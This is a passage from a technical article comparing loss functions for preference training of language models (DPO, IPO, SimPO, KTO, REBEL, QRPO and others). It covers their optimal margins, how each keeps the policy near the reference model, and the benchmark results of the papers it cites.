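SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) is a 2023 method by Yao Zhao and others. The original version also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out. IPO (identity preference optimization) comes from Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. The last three losses had no counterpart in preference training when Tang and colleagues wrote their paper.

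The squared loss is the only one of the six that starts to rise again once the margin passes 1. A pair with a margin of 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a pair with a margin of $-1$, which the scores order wrongly. The Savage loss is squared error applied to a sigmoid, since $(1-\sigma(m))^2=1/(1+e^m)^2$. It never exceeds 1 and its slope is almost zero on the worst mistakes, so one mislabelled pair has little effect. This makes it a good choice when the worst mistakes come from wrong labels, but a poor one when they are real.

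All six functions slope downwards at a margin of zero. For a smooth convex $f$, this is enough to make the loss consistent, which means that if the model can fit a separate margin to every pair, the best margin favours the answer that most people prefer.

Tang and colleagues also generalise the argument behind DPO. Suppose a developer trains a reward model by minimising the average of $f$ over score differences, then finds the best policy under the KL penalty. According to their theorem, minimising the same $f$ directly over policies gives the same policy. The proof uses DPO's substitution, which makes searching over scores equivalent to searching over policies.

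The theorem compares two routes with the same loss, and it requires both to reach the exact minimum. DPO, SLiC and IPO generally don't share an optimum, and the theorem doesn't imply that they do.

### What the best margin reveals about people's choices

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers. The average loss is then

$$0.8\,f(m)+0.2\,f(-m),$$

where $m$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. For the logistic loss, the derivative is $\sigma(m)-0.8$, so the best margin is $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.386$. For the squared loss, the derivative is $1.6(m-1)+0.4(m+1)=2m-1.2$, which is zero at 0.6. The average hinge loss equals $1-0.6m$ as long as $m$ lies between −1 and 1, and $0.2(1+m)$ beyond that, so it falls until $m=1$ and then rises.

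The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives these best margins:

| Loss | 60% prefer the first answer | 80% | 95% | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 0.405 | 1.386 | 2.944 | Infinite |
| Exponential | 0.203 | 0.693 | 1.472 | Infinite |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 or more |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer in a pair. With the logistic loss, the best margin is the log odds of that preference, and the sigmoid converts it back to 80%. With the squared loss, the best margin $m$ is the share of people who prefer the first answer minus the share who prefer the second, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the probability is $(1+m)/2$. With the hinge loss, the best margin depends only on which answer the majority prefers. It is the same for a 60 to 40 split as for a 95 to 5 split,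 so nobody can recover the percentages from it.

These figures assume that the model can set each margin separately. In practice, the margins are differences between scores, so they constrain each other. Tang and colleagues point out that the squared loss still has a simple solution, in which an answer's score depends on its average probability of beating the other answers in the data, whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

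### Why Azar and colleagues proposed IPO

The logistic loss has no finite optimum when every label agrees, as in the DPO example with one-sided labels, because its slope is negative at every margin. Azar and colleagues regarded this as a failure of DPO and replaced the logistic loss with a squared loss, which has a finite target.

They illustrated the problem with three possible answers. The data consist of three pairs, in which the first answer beats the second and the third, and the second beats the third. The reference model gives each answer probability one third. In Tang and colleagues' version of the experiment, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all drive the probability of the first answer towards 1 even with $\beta=1$, while the hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses keep the policy closer to the reference.

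The squared loss cannot reach zero here, because all three margins would have to equal 1, and the first two must add up to the third. It is smallest at margins of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, which with $\beta=1$ give the three answers probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. With the hinge loss, small steps from the reference stop at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, where the loss reaches zero.

However, a finite target can still allow a large change in the model's probabilities. The target applies to $m=\beta\rho$, so the change in the log-ratios is $1/\beta$ times as large. With $\beta=0.1$ and the squared loss, the first answer's probability becomes 0.999, close to DPO's limit of 1.

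Many implementations write the IPO loss as $(\rho-1/(2\beta))^2$ instead of $(\beta\rho-1)^2$. With $\beta=0.1$, the first version is minimised at $\rho=5$, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by 148, and the second at $\rho=10$, which multiplies them by 22,026. Two papers that report IPO with $\beta=0.1$ may therefore have trained towards very different policies.

The infinite optimum matters more the longer training runs, because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows. If gradient descent with learning rate 1 acted directly on the margin, going from 0 to 3 would take about 22 steps and going from 3 to 6 about 390. Tang and colleagues say that people's preferences are almost never deterministic, so they expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably well in practice. Their argument is less reassuring for datasets with one label per pair, and it doesn't apply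 to pairs labelled by which model wrote each answer, since those labels are deterministic by construction.

### How the loss limits departure from the reference model

Like DPO, the other methods have no separate KL penalty, so what keeps the policy near the reference model is the shape of $f$, together with the fact that training starts there. Tang and colleagues analyse this with a Taylor expansion, an approximation that is accurate while $\rho$ is small:

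$$f(\beta\rho)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\rho+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2.$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the second term favours raising the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The third term penalises the square of $\rho$ and is zero when the policy has not moved. Their sum is smallest at a margin of $|f'(0)|/f''(0)$, which is 1 for the squared loss and 2 for the logistic loss. Near the start, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with half the $\beta$.

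*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that IPO's target margin provides regularisation that DPO lacks. This overstates the difference, since the logistic loss has the same quadratic penalty at half the relative strength. The losses differ qualitatively only at large margins, where the logistic loss still falls slightly as the margin grows, the hinge loss is flat, and the squared loss rises.

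The penalty on $\rho^2$ also differs from the KL penalty of reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues show that the gradients of the two penalties point in the same direction if the answers come from the current policy. In offline training the answers come from a fixed dataset, so the squared penalty covers only those answers. Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example using mixtures of Gaussian distributions, where the squared penalty has several local minima, some of them far from the reference distribution. Gradient descent can get stuck in one of these minima while the KL divergence remains large.

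They then measured the KL divergence and the squared penalty while training language models on summaries of Reddit posts. The two rose together as long as the policy stayed near the reference model, but with a small $\beta$ the squared penalty grew quickly and the relation became much weaker. Where they were related, the divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both therefore varied by a factor of about 100, and the divergence was about ten times larger throughout. Tang and colleagues conclude that the divergence varies ten times as much, but this is true only in absolute terms and doesn't show that the divergence was harder to control.

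### A controlled comparison

To compare the losses fairly, Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. They treated its preferences as the truth and used it to relabel the whole dataset. They then trained much smaller language models on these labels, using each of the six losses with several values of $\beta$ and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000, the preference model compared the smaller models' summaries with those of a fixed opponent.

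For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model increased. During the fall, the policies kept fitting the offline labels, but the judge that had produced those labels chose their summaries less often. The peak win rate was about the same for all six losses and came at a similar divergence.

The losses did differ in their best $\beta$, which was around 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and around 10 for most of the others. At a large fixed $\beta$, those two quadratic losses also kept the policy closest to its starting point, the hinge loss came next, and the other three allowed the most movement. The Taylor expansion explains only part of this. In the expansion, the exponential loss has the same strength as the squared loss, so it must allow more movement because of its behaviour at larger margins.

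In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and asked PaLM-2, a Google language model, to compare 2,000 summaries with those of the SFT model. All the losses now did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were similar. The methods also performed about equally well in direct comparisons at $\beta=0.1$. Choosing a suitable $\beta$ mattered more than choosing the loss. The evidence comes from one task and small models, but it fits the theory, because the losses have similar slopes and curvatures near zero, apart from a difference in scale that adjusting $\beta$ can offset.

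### Can the loss and the model of choice be selected separately?

Log loss and squared error on probabilities are strictly proper, which means that only the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Applying a proper loss to a margin also requires an increasing function $F$ that converts the margin into the probability of a choice. $F$ is the model of human choice, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is the sigmoid.

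In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the Bradley–Terry model has become too restrictive for researchers who want to modify DPO. Their main theorem is that for any loss that strictly decreases as the margin grows, and any strictly increasing $F$, there is a strictly proper loss that reproduces the chosen loss when combined with $F$. They conclude that developers can select the loss without regard to the choice model.

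The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex, although nearly all variants of DPO use convex losses. It covers the Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues list as convex but which is concave for margins below −0.69. IPO's squared loss is convex but falls outside the theorem because it rises again beyond its target. The hinge loss isn't strictly decreasing either, since it is flat beyond a margin of 1.

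Zhou and colleagues also use a wider class of choice models than Bradley–Terry. The probabilities of choosing the first answer and the second may add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that a person declines to choose, for example because they find a poem and a proof incomparable.

The theorem is weaker than it seems, as the exponential loss with the sigmoid as $F$ shows. A proper loss has two parts, the loss when a person chooses the first answer and the loss when they choose the second. The theorem fixes one part and constructs the other to match. If the first part is $e^{-m}$, the matching second part is $m$. With 80% preferring the first answer, the average loss is $0.8e^{-m}+0.2m$, which is lowest at $m=1.386$, where the sigmoid correctly returns 80%.

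Preference training uses a different second part because it applies the same function to whichever answer won, so the loss for the opposite choice is $e^{m}$. The best margin is then 0.693, which the sigmoid converts to 67%. Recovering 80% requires $\sigma(2m)$ as the choice model. By the theorem, a suitable proper loss exists for any combination, but ordinary training on pairs does not generally minimise it. A developer who only wants the better answer to score higher can ignore this, but one who wants to interpret margins as probabilities has to match the choice model to the loss.

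Zhou and colleagues tested one non-convex loss in what they call a toy experiment. The loss follows the exponential loss on most pairs but levels off at a ceiling $a$ on badly misordered ones. They used it to train Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and had a Gemini model compare the answers with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss. The non-convex version won 53.0% of comparisons with $a = 3$, 54.5% with $a = 6$ and 44.6% with $a = 10$, averaged over two runs. This shows that training with such a loss is possible, but it is little evidence that developers should prefer it, particularly since the experiment did not compare it with DPO.

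### SimPO changes the score

SimPO, simple preference optimization, often appears in lists of alternative losses. Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen proposed it in 2024. It keeps the log loss and changes what goes into it:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The score is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token and doesn't use a reference model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that one can also treat SimPO as using a uniform reference model. If every token has the same reference probability, dividing by the length leaves the same constant in both scores, and it cancels when the scores are subtracted.

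The new score can reverse the order of two answers. In the earlier DPO example, the policy's log-probabilities were −40 for the preferred answer and −45 for the rejected one, the margin was 0.3 and the loss was 0.554. Suppose the preferred answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one 30. The averages per token are −2 and −1.5, so SimPO scores the rejected answer higher. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the values used in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), the score difference is −1 and the loss is 2.127.

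According to *ConfPO* (2025), $\gamma$ is meant to ensure that the preferred answer scores higher by at least that amount. The log loss keeps falling after the difference passes $\gamma$, so there is no finite target as in IPO. Zhou and colleagues show that their framework allows such a term if people can decline to choose. Taken literally, $\gamma=1$ then means that when two answers have equal scores, 27% of people choose each one and 46% decline. Ordinary preference pairs do not record who declined, so $\gamma$ is better understood as a training setting than as a finding about human choice.

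Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, reaches a similar result from the hinge loss. He multiplies the reference model's part of the margin by a separate coefficient. Setting this coefficient to zero removes the reference model, and adding a constant margin then gives something close to SimPO with a hinge. He also claims that hinge-based DPO would learn almost nothing when training begins at the reference model, because its loss is already zero. That follows from his version, $\max(0,-m)$, which omits the 1 used in SLiC. With the 1, the loss starts at 1 with a slope of −1. DPO's own loss starts at 0.693, not very close to zero as he suggests.

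### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*ConfPO* reports that SimPO clearly outperforms DPO on two benchmarks, while many other variants show no consistent advantage. Such results are hard to interpret unless every method was tuned equally. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of eight methods. They tested models with 3 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and larger ones on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests where a language model judges the answers.

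Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, covers more methods with less tuning. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each, on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The results for the methods discussed here are as follows:

| Method | Reddit summaries, win rate after tuning | Arena-Hard, win rate of 8B model after tuning | GSM8K, accuracy without tuning |
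|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| Hinge loss | – | – | 49.9% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% | 38.2% |

With tuning, DPO and IPO perform about equally well. SimPO leads on Arena-Hard, but its lead is within the margin of error, which is about two points either way for each score. IPO did best on another benchmark with a different 7-billion-parameter model, so no method was best in every comparison.

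Gorbatovski and colleagues found one difference that remained after tuning. At 7 and 8 billion parameters, methods that compare the two answers in a pair did better than methods that raise or lower each answer's score separately. On Arena-Hard, four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and four separate-score methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. The researchers suspect that some of the training in separate-score methods only shifts all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't help separate good answers from bad ones.

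Li found no variant significantly better than DPO and concluded that changing the loss is worth about one percentage point. His experiment can't support such a precise estimate. The best variant beat DPO by 4.1 points and still failed his significance test, which was strict to allow for 19 comparisons, so advantages of several points could have gone undetected. He also discovered that a bug had kept the data in the same order across supposedly different runs. When he fixed it and repeated the main comparisons, the ranking of the main methods at this size didn't change, with IPO at 52.2%, DPO at 49.1% and SimPO at 38.7%.

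SimPO's poor score probably has more to do with its settings than with its design. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. Because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, the score difference reaches $\gamma$ only when the two averages differ by 5, so a typical token of the preferred answer must be 148 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a factor of 1.6 is enough. But the settings can't be the whole explanation, because with a 7-billion-parameter model the same unusual values gave the best result of any method, 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

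Giving every method the same $\beta$ does not tune them equally, and other settings matter too. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes two DPO runs on the same data, one with $\beta=0.01$ and the other with $\beta=0.02$ and half the learning rate. Their training and validation losses were nearly indistinguishable, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed substantially. A developer who tuned $\beta$ and the learning rate by validation loss alone would have no basis for choosing between the two policies.

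## Other kinds of target: graded labels, single verdicts and numeric scores

The losses so far all use pairs of answers with one marked as better. People and programs also produce other kinds of judgement, such as "slightly better", a thumbs-up or a score out of ten. Each can serve as a target if the model makes a matching kind of prediction.

### Probabilities in place of certain choices

The smallest change keeps the pairs and alters only the target. Log loss accepts any probability as a target, not just 0 or 1. With target $t$ for the preferred answer and margin $m$, the loss is

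$$\ell=-t\log\sigma(m)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-m),$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(m)-t$. A target of 1 has no finite optimum, but with $t=0.9$ the derivative is zero at $m=\log 9=2.197$. The loss there is 0.325, and by a margin of 5 it has risen again to 0.507.

This technique, label smoothing, is much older than preference training. Eric Mitchell applied it to DPO in 2023, for datasets with some wrong labels, and called the result conservative DPO. As with IPO, the finite optimum can lie far from the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds between the two answers grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion.

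Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$. Writing $L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss, they propose

$$\ell=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the derivative is $\sigma(m)-1.125$, so the target lies above 1. This makes sense once many labels are averaged. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and 10% of the labels flip, the recorded share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The three losses then lead to these predictions:

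| Loss | Target for the recorded winner | Predicted share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 74% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.9 | 69% |
| Robust DPO | 1.125 | 80% |

The flips have already pulled the recorded share towards one half, and smoothing pulls it further. Robust DPO reverses the effect of the flips, and Chowdhury and colleagues prove that its loss, averaged over the flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Christiano and colleagues' older approach, which includes the errors in the predicted probability, also leads to 80% if the assumed error rate is right.

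Robust DPO has the drawback that its loss on a pair with a single label falls without limit as the margin grows, because the derivative never rises above −0.125. It corrects a bias that appears across many labels, but it doesn't restrain overconfidence on single labels as conservative DPO does.

Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped some preference labels in film-review and dialogue data. DPO became much worse at high noise rates, and robust DPO performed better than both DPO and conservative DPO. In practice nobody knows the flip rate, so they chose its value by cross-validation.

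Neither method adds information about a particular pair, because $\varepsilon$ is the same for all pairs. A target that varies from pair to pair requires another source, such as a separate model's estimates or the labellers themselves.

### Degrees of preference

In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets, labellers chose one of seven grades, from "significantly worse" (−3) through "about equal" (0) to "significantly better" (+3). Developers have mostly used such grades by modifying the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted up to 3 from the score difference, depending on the grade. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. Apple used soft labels, with targets from 0.95 for the strongest preference to 0.65 for the weakest. For these two targets, the loss is smallest at score differences of 2.94 and 0.62.

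Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that these numbers come from intuition and that no model of how people assign grades lies behind them. They use ordinal regression instead, an established statistical method for ordered categories. The reward model still gives each answer a score, and $d$ is the difference between the two scores. Six thresholds $c_k$ divide the number line into seven intervals, one per grade, and

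$$P(\text{grade}\le k)=\sigma(c_k-d).$$

The probability of a grade is the difference between two neighbouring values, and the loss is again minus the logarithm of the observed grade's probability. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

Take thresholds of −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the familiar score difference of 0.8. The predicted probabilities are:

| −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
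|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.123 | 0.211 | 0.243 | 0.232 | 0.100 |

The loss is 1.42 if the labeller chose "slightly better" (+1) and 2.31 if they chose "significantly better". For "slightly better", the loss is lowest at $d=1$, halfway between the thresholds 0.5 and 1.5. If $d$ is above 1, a training step moves the scores closer together, which never happens with a plain choice and a target of 1. Only the two extreme grades have no finite $d$ that minimises the loss. But if every difference already lies in the interval for its grade, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds.

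They trained three language models as reward models on each of the two datasets. Averaged over these six settings, the accuracies are:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Multiplied loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The ordinal loss is the best single choice, but at least one of the hand-made losses beat it in five of the twelve comparisons. These tables omit the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so they don't show how much the grades themselves contribute.

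A separate test does include it, in the setting where the ordinal loss did best. The ordinal model ordered 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, against 433 for plain Bradley–Terry. Its errors were also smaller, with an average margin of 0.50 instead of 3.83. But the penalty on the thresholds probably shrinks all the scores, so part of that difference may only reflect the change of scale.

On 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. On validation data, the figures were about 55% and 85%. The best model trained with a hand-made loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16.1% and 48.7% on the test examples. Guessing at random among the seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time.

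A graded target keeps the order of the grades without assuming anything about the distances between them. It still assumes that all labellers mean the same thing by "slightly better", because it uses one set of thresholds for everyone.

### Verdicts on single answers

A user who clicks a thumbs-up button judges one answer without comparing it with another. The record consists of a prompt, an answer and a verdict of good or bad. Such records are cheap to collect, and they can show that two answers to the same prompt were both good or both bad, which a preference pair cannot.

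With only one answer, there is no second score to subtract. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a reference point instead, an idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. With the median values from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the subjective value of gaining 100 dollars is 57.5 and that of losing 100 dollars is −129.5.

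KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) replaces the dollars with the answer's log-ratio $r$. The loss is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{for a good answer,}\\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{for a bad one.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over answers generated by the policy. Generating those answers during training would be slow, so the trainer instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. This estimate is biased but quick to calculate, and the trainer treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

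Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=1$ and both weights are 1. A good answer with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of $1-\sigma(0.1)=0.475$, and a bad answer with a log-ratio of −1 has a loss of $1-\sigma(0.2)=0.450$. If a crude change during training raised the good answer's log-ratio to 3 but also raised $z_0$ to 2, the answer's loss would still be 0.475. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the model therefore has to learn what specifically makes an answer good.

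The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are meant to represent the asymmetry between gains and losses, but the analogy with loss aversion is loose. Both are 1 by default. When one kind of verdict is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the good answers together count for between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With ten bad answers for every good one, that means $\lambda_U=1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. Gains then weigh at least as much as losses, whereas Kahneman and Tversky found that people give losses more weight. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving the bad answers more total weight may work better.

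KTO also has no logarithm in its loss, which matters more than the psychology. Suppose a share $q$ of users call an answer good, and write $s$ for $\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))$. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, the average loss is

$$q(1-s)+(1-q)s=q+(1-2q)s.$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so if $q$ is above one half, the loss is lowest at $s=1$, whether 60% or 95% of users liked the answer. A model trained with KTO, like one trained with the hinge loss, therefore learns which verdict is more common but not how common it is. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the method resolves disagreement in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

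As with the Savage loss, the worst mistakes also have little influence, whether or not the verdict was wrong. If a good answer has $\beta(r-z_0)=-5$, the slope of the loss has magnitude 0.007, compared with 0.993 for log loss.

In their main experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single verdicts, labelling the preferred answer good and the rejected one bad. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these verdicts with KTO scored 53.5% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, compared with 40.0% after DPO on the same data and 39.0% before either kind of training. Training with KTO on only one of the two answers from each pair gave a score of 50.0%. KTO without the reference point gave 49.5%. With a Llama model of the same size, they could discard 90% of the good answers and KTO still did better than DPO.

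Later evidence is less favourable to KTO. The SimPO paper reports that KTO did worse than both SimPO and DPO on chat benchmarks. Partly for this reason, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) left KTO out of a large comparison. KTO is still used where responses are judged individually rather than in pairs, or where good and bad verdicts are unequal in number, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

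If all the answers are judged good, the obvious method is ordinary SFT on them. Training on only bad answers is harder, because lowering their log-probabilities has no natural stopping point, as unlikelihood training showed. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) derive an objective that lowers these log-probabilities while penalising the KL divergence, with the reference model as its first argument.

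The best policy depends on the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer 20% of the time. With a weight of 5, which is 1/0.2, the best policy never gives that answer and keeps the relative frequencies of all the others. With a weight of 10, it still gives the bad answer 11% of the time. Below 5, the objective has no maximum, so training could keep increasing it forever. The right weight depends on how often the reference model gives bad answers to each prompt, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues tune a single weight for all prompts.

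### Differences between scores

Reward models and automatic tests produce numeric scores, and developers often turn these into pairs by marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) does this with solutions to mathematics problems that a language model has scored between 0 and 1. After training, models chose the best solution strategy 68–78% of the time, up from 35–46%.

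The paper claims that the policy's margins come to equal the differences in score, but this does not follow from the loss it uses. For scores of 0.9 and 0.2 the margin would be 0.7, which minimises the DPO loss only if the higher-scoring solution wins $\sigma(0.7)=67\%$ of the comparisons. Here it wins all of them, so no finite margin minimises the loss. The scores affect which pairs enter the training data, but each pair's label records only which solution is preferred.

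Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the difference itself as the target. Each record contains a prompt, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and their scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. With $\rho$ now standing for the first answer's log-ratio minus the second's, the loss is

$$\ell=\big(\beta\rho-(r_1-r_2)\big)^2.$$

The formula comes from the same closed-form solution as DPO, and the normalising term cancels for the same reason. Unlike DPO, it does not need the Bradley–Terry model. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the policy from the earlier DPO example has $\beta\rho=0.3$, so the loss is $(0.3-0.8)^2=0.25$. The loss reaches zero at $\rho=8$, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If the scores were 1.2 and 1.1, the same policy's $\beta\rho$ would exceed the score difference of 0.1, and training would lower $\rho$. IPO also uses a squared loss, but its target is the same for every pair.

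The target is a number with a scale, so errors in that scale change the best $\rho$. For example, doubling all of a reward model's scores also doubles the best $\rho$.

Gao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall below that of any other policy. Apart from a term that shrinks with more rounds of training, the bound grows with $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average squared error on new pairs. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the other policy to its probability under the source of the data. A small loss therefore gives a useful guarantee only against policies that write answers similar to those in the data. For whole texts, $C$ can be very large. If the other policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the source does, the ratio for that answer is about 13,800.

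The first experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, which GPT-4 compared with human-written ones. At 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL won 70.2% of comparisons, PPO 67.4% and DPO 53.7%. DPO trained on a fixed set of human choices, while the other two generated new summaries that a reward model scored, so the gap between DPO and the other two is weak evidence about the loss. A version of DPO that also generated new summaries and used the same reward model won 63.1%.

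In the cleanest test, Gao and colleagues trained REBEL and DPO on the same pairs of answers. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers per prompt and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. After one round of training, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3% for REBEL and 44.9% for DPO. Without the length correction, the rates were nearly equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%.

### The score of a single answer

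If scores are available, it should be possible to train on one answer at a time. For a single answer the closed-form solution reads

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x),$$

and the right-hand side could serve as the target of a squared loss. The difficulty is $Z(x)$, which no second answer now cancels. It is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, so one could estimate it from a sample. But with $\beta=0.1$, an answer with a score of 3 contributes $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, and rare high scores dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed scores a reasonable estimate would need about $10^{40}$ answers.

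Their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), changes the reward so that $Z$ is known in advance. It replaces the score with its quantile $u$, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original scores looked like, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (provided that ties are rare). The average is then a simple integral:

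$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203 and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.770 for every prompt. The loss for one answer is therefore $\big(u-0.770-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)^2$. Its targets look like this:

| Quantile of the answer | Target for $\beta$ × log-ratio | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | × 10 |
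| 0.9 | 0.130 | × 3.7 |
| 0.77 | 0 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.270 | × 0.07 |

Only answers in the top 23% should become more likely, and none by more than a factor of about 10. If an answer at the 0.9 quantile already has a log-ratio of 2, the loss is $(0.130-0.2)^2=0.005$, and training lowers the answer's probability. The best policy resembles best-of-N sampling with $N=1/\beta+1$, which is 11 here.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, starting from Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. They selected the best settings on validation data and gave every method the same reward model. The first four columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last shows the average share of tests that Llama's programs passed on LeetCode, a set of coding problems:

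| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO leads clearly on Llama with UltraFeedback, but elsewhere its advantage is small or absent. REBEL, which had looked better than DPO in 2024, did worse than DPO in four of the five columns and matched it in the other. REBEL was run here with a fixed reference model and without the repeated rounds of its original design. Even so, the result suggests that knowing the size of the difference between two scores helps less than one might expect.

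The scores did help to limit the preference for long answers. The reward model had been trained not to favour them. In the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the implicit rewards of DPO and SimPO still rose with answer length, while those of QRPO and REBEL hardly did. Reducing the scores to choices seems to have brought back the preference for length.

QRPO uses less of the score than its description as a method for absolute rewards suggests. A quantile depends only on the order of the scores, so the best of a set of terrible answers has the same target as the best of a set of excellent ones. Developers also have to estimate the quantile from a few reference answers. For Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues used one per prompt, so $u$ could only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the training answer scored at least as high as the reference answer. Their good results on this dataset therefore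 came from comparing two answers, although the reference answer doesn't appear in the loss.

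## Preferences that no single score can fit

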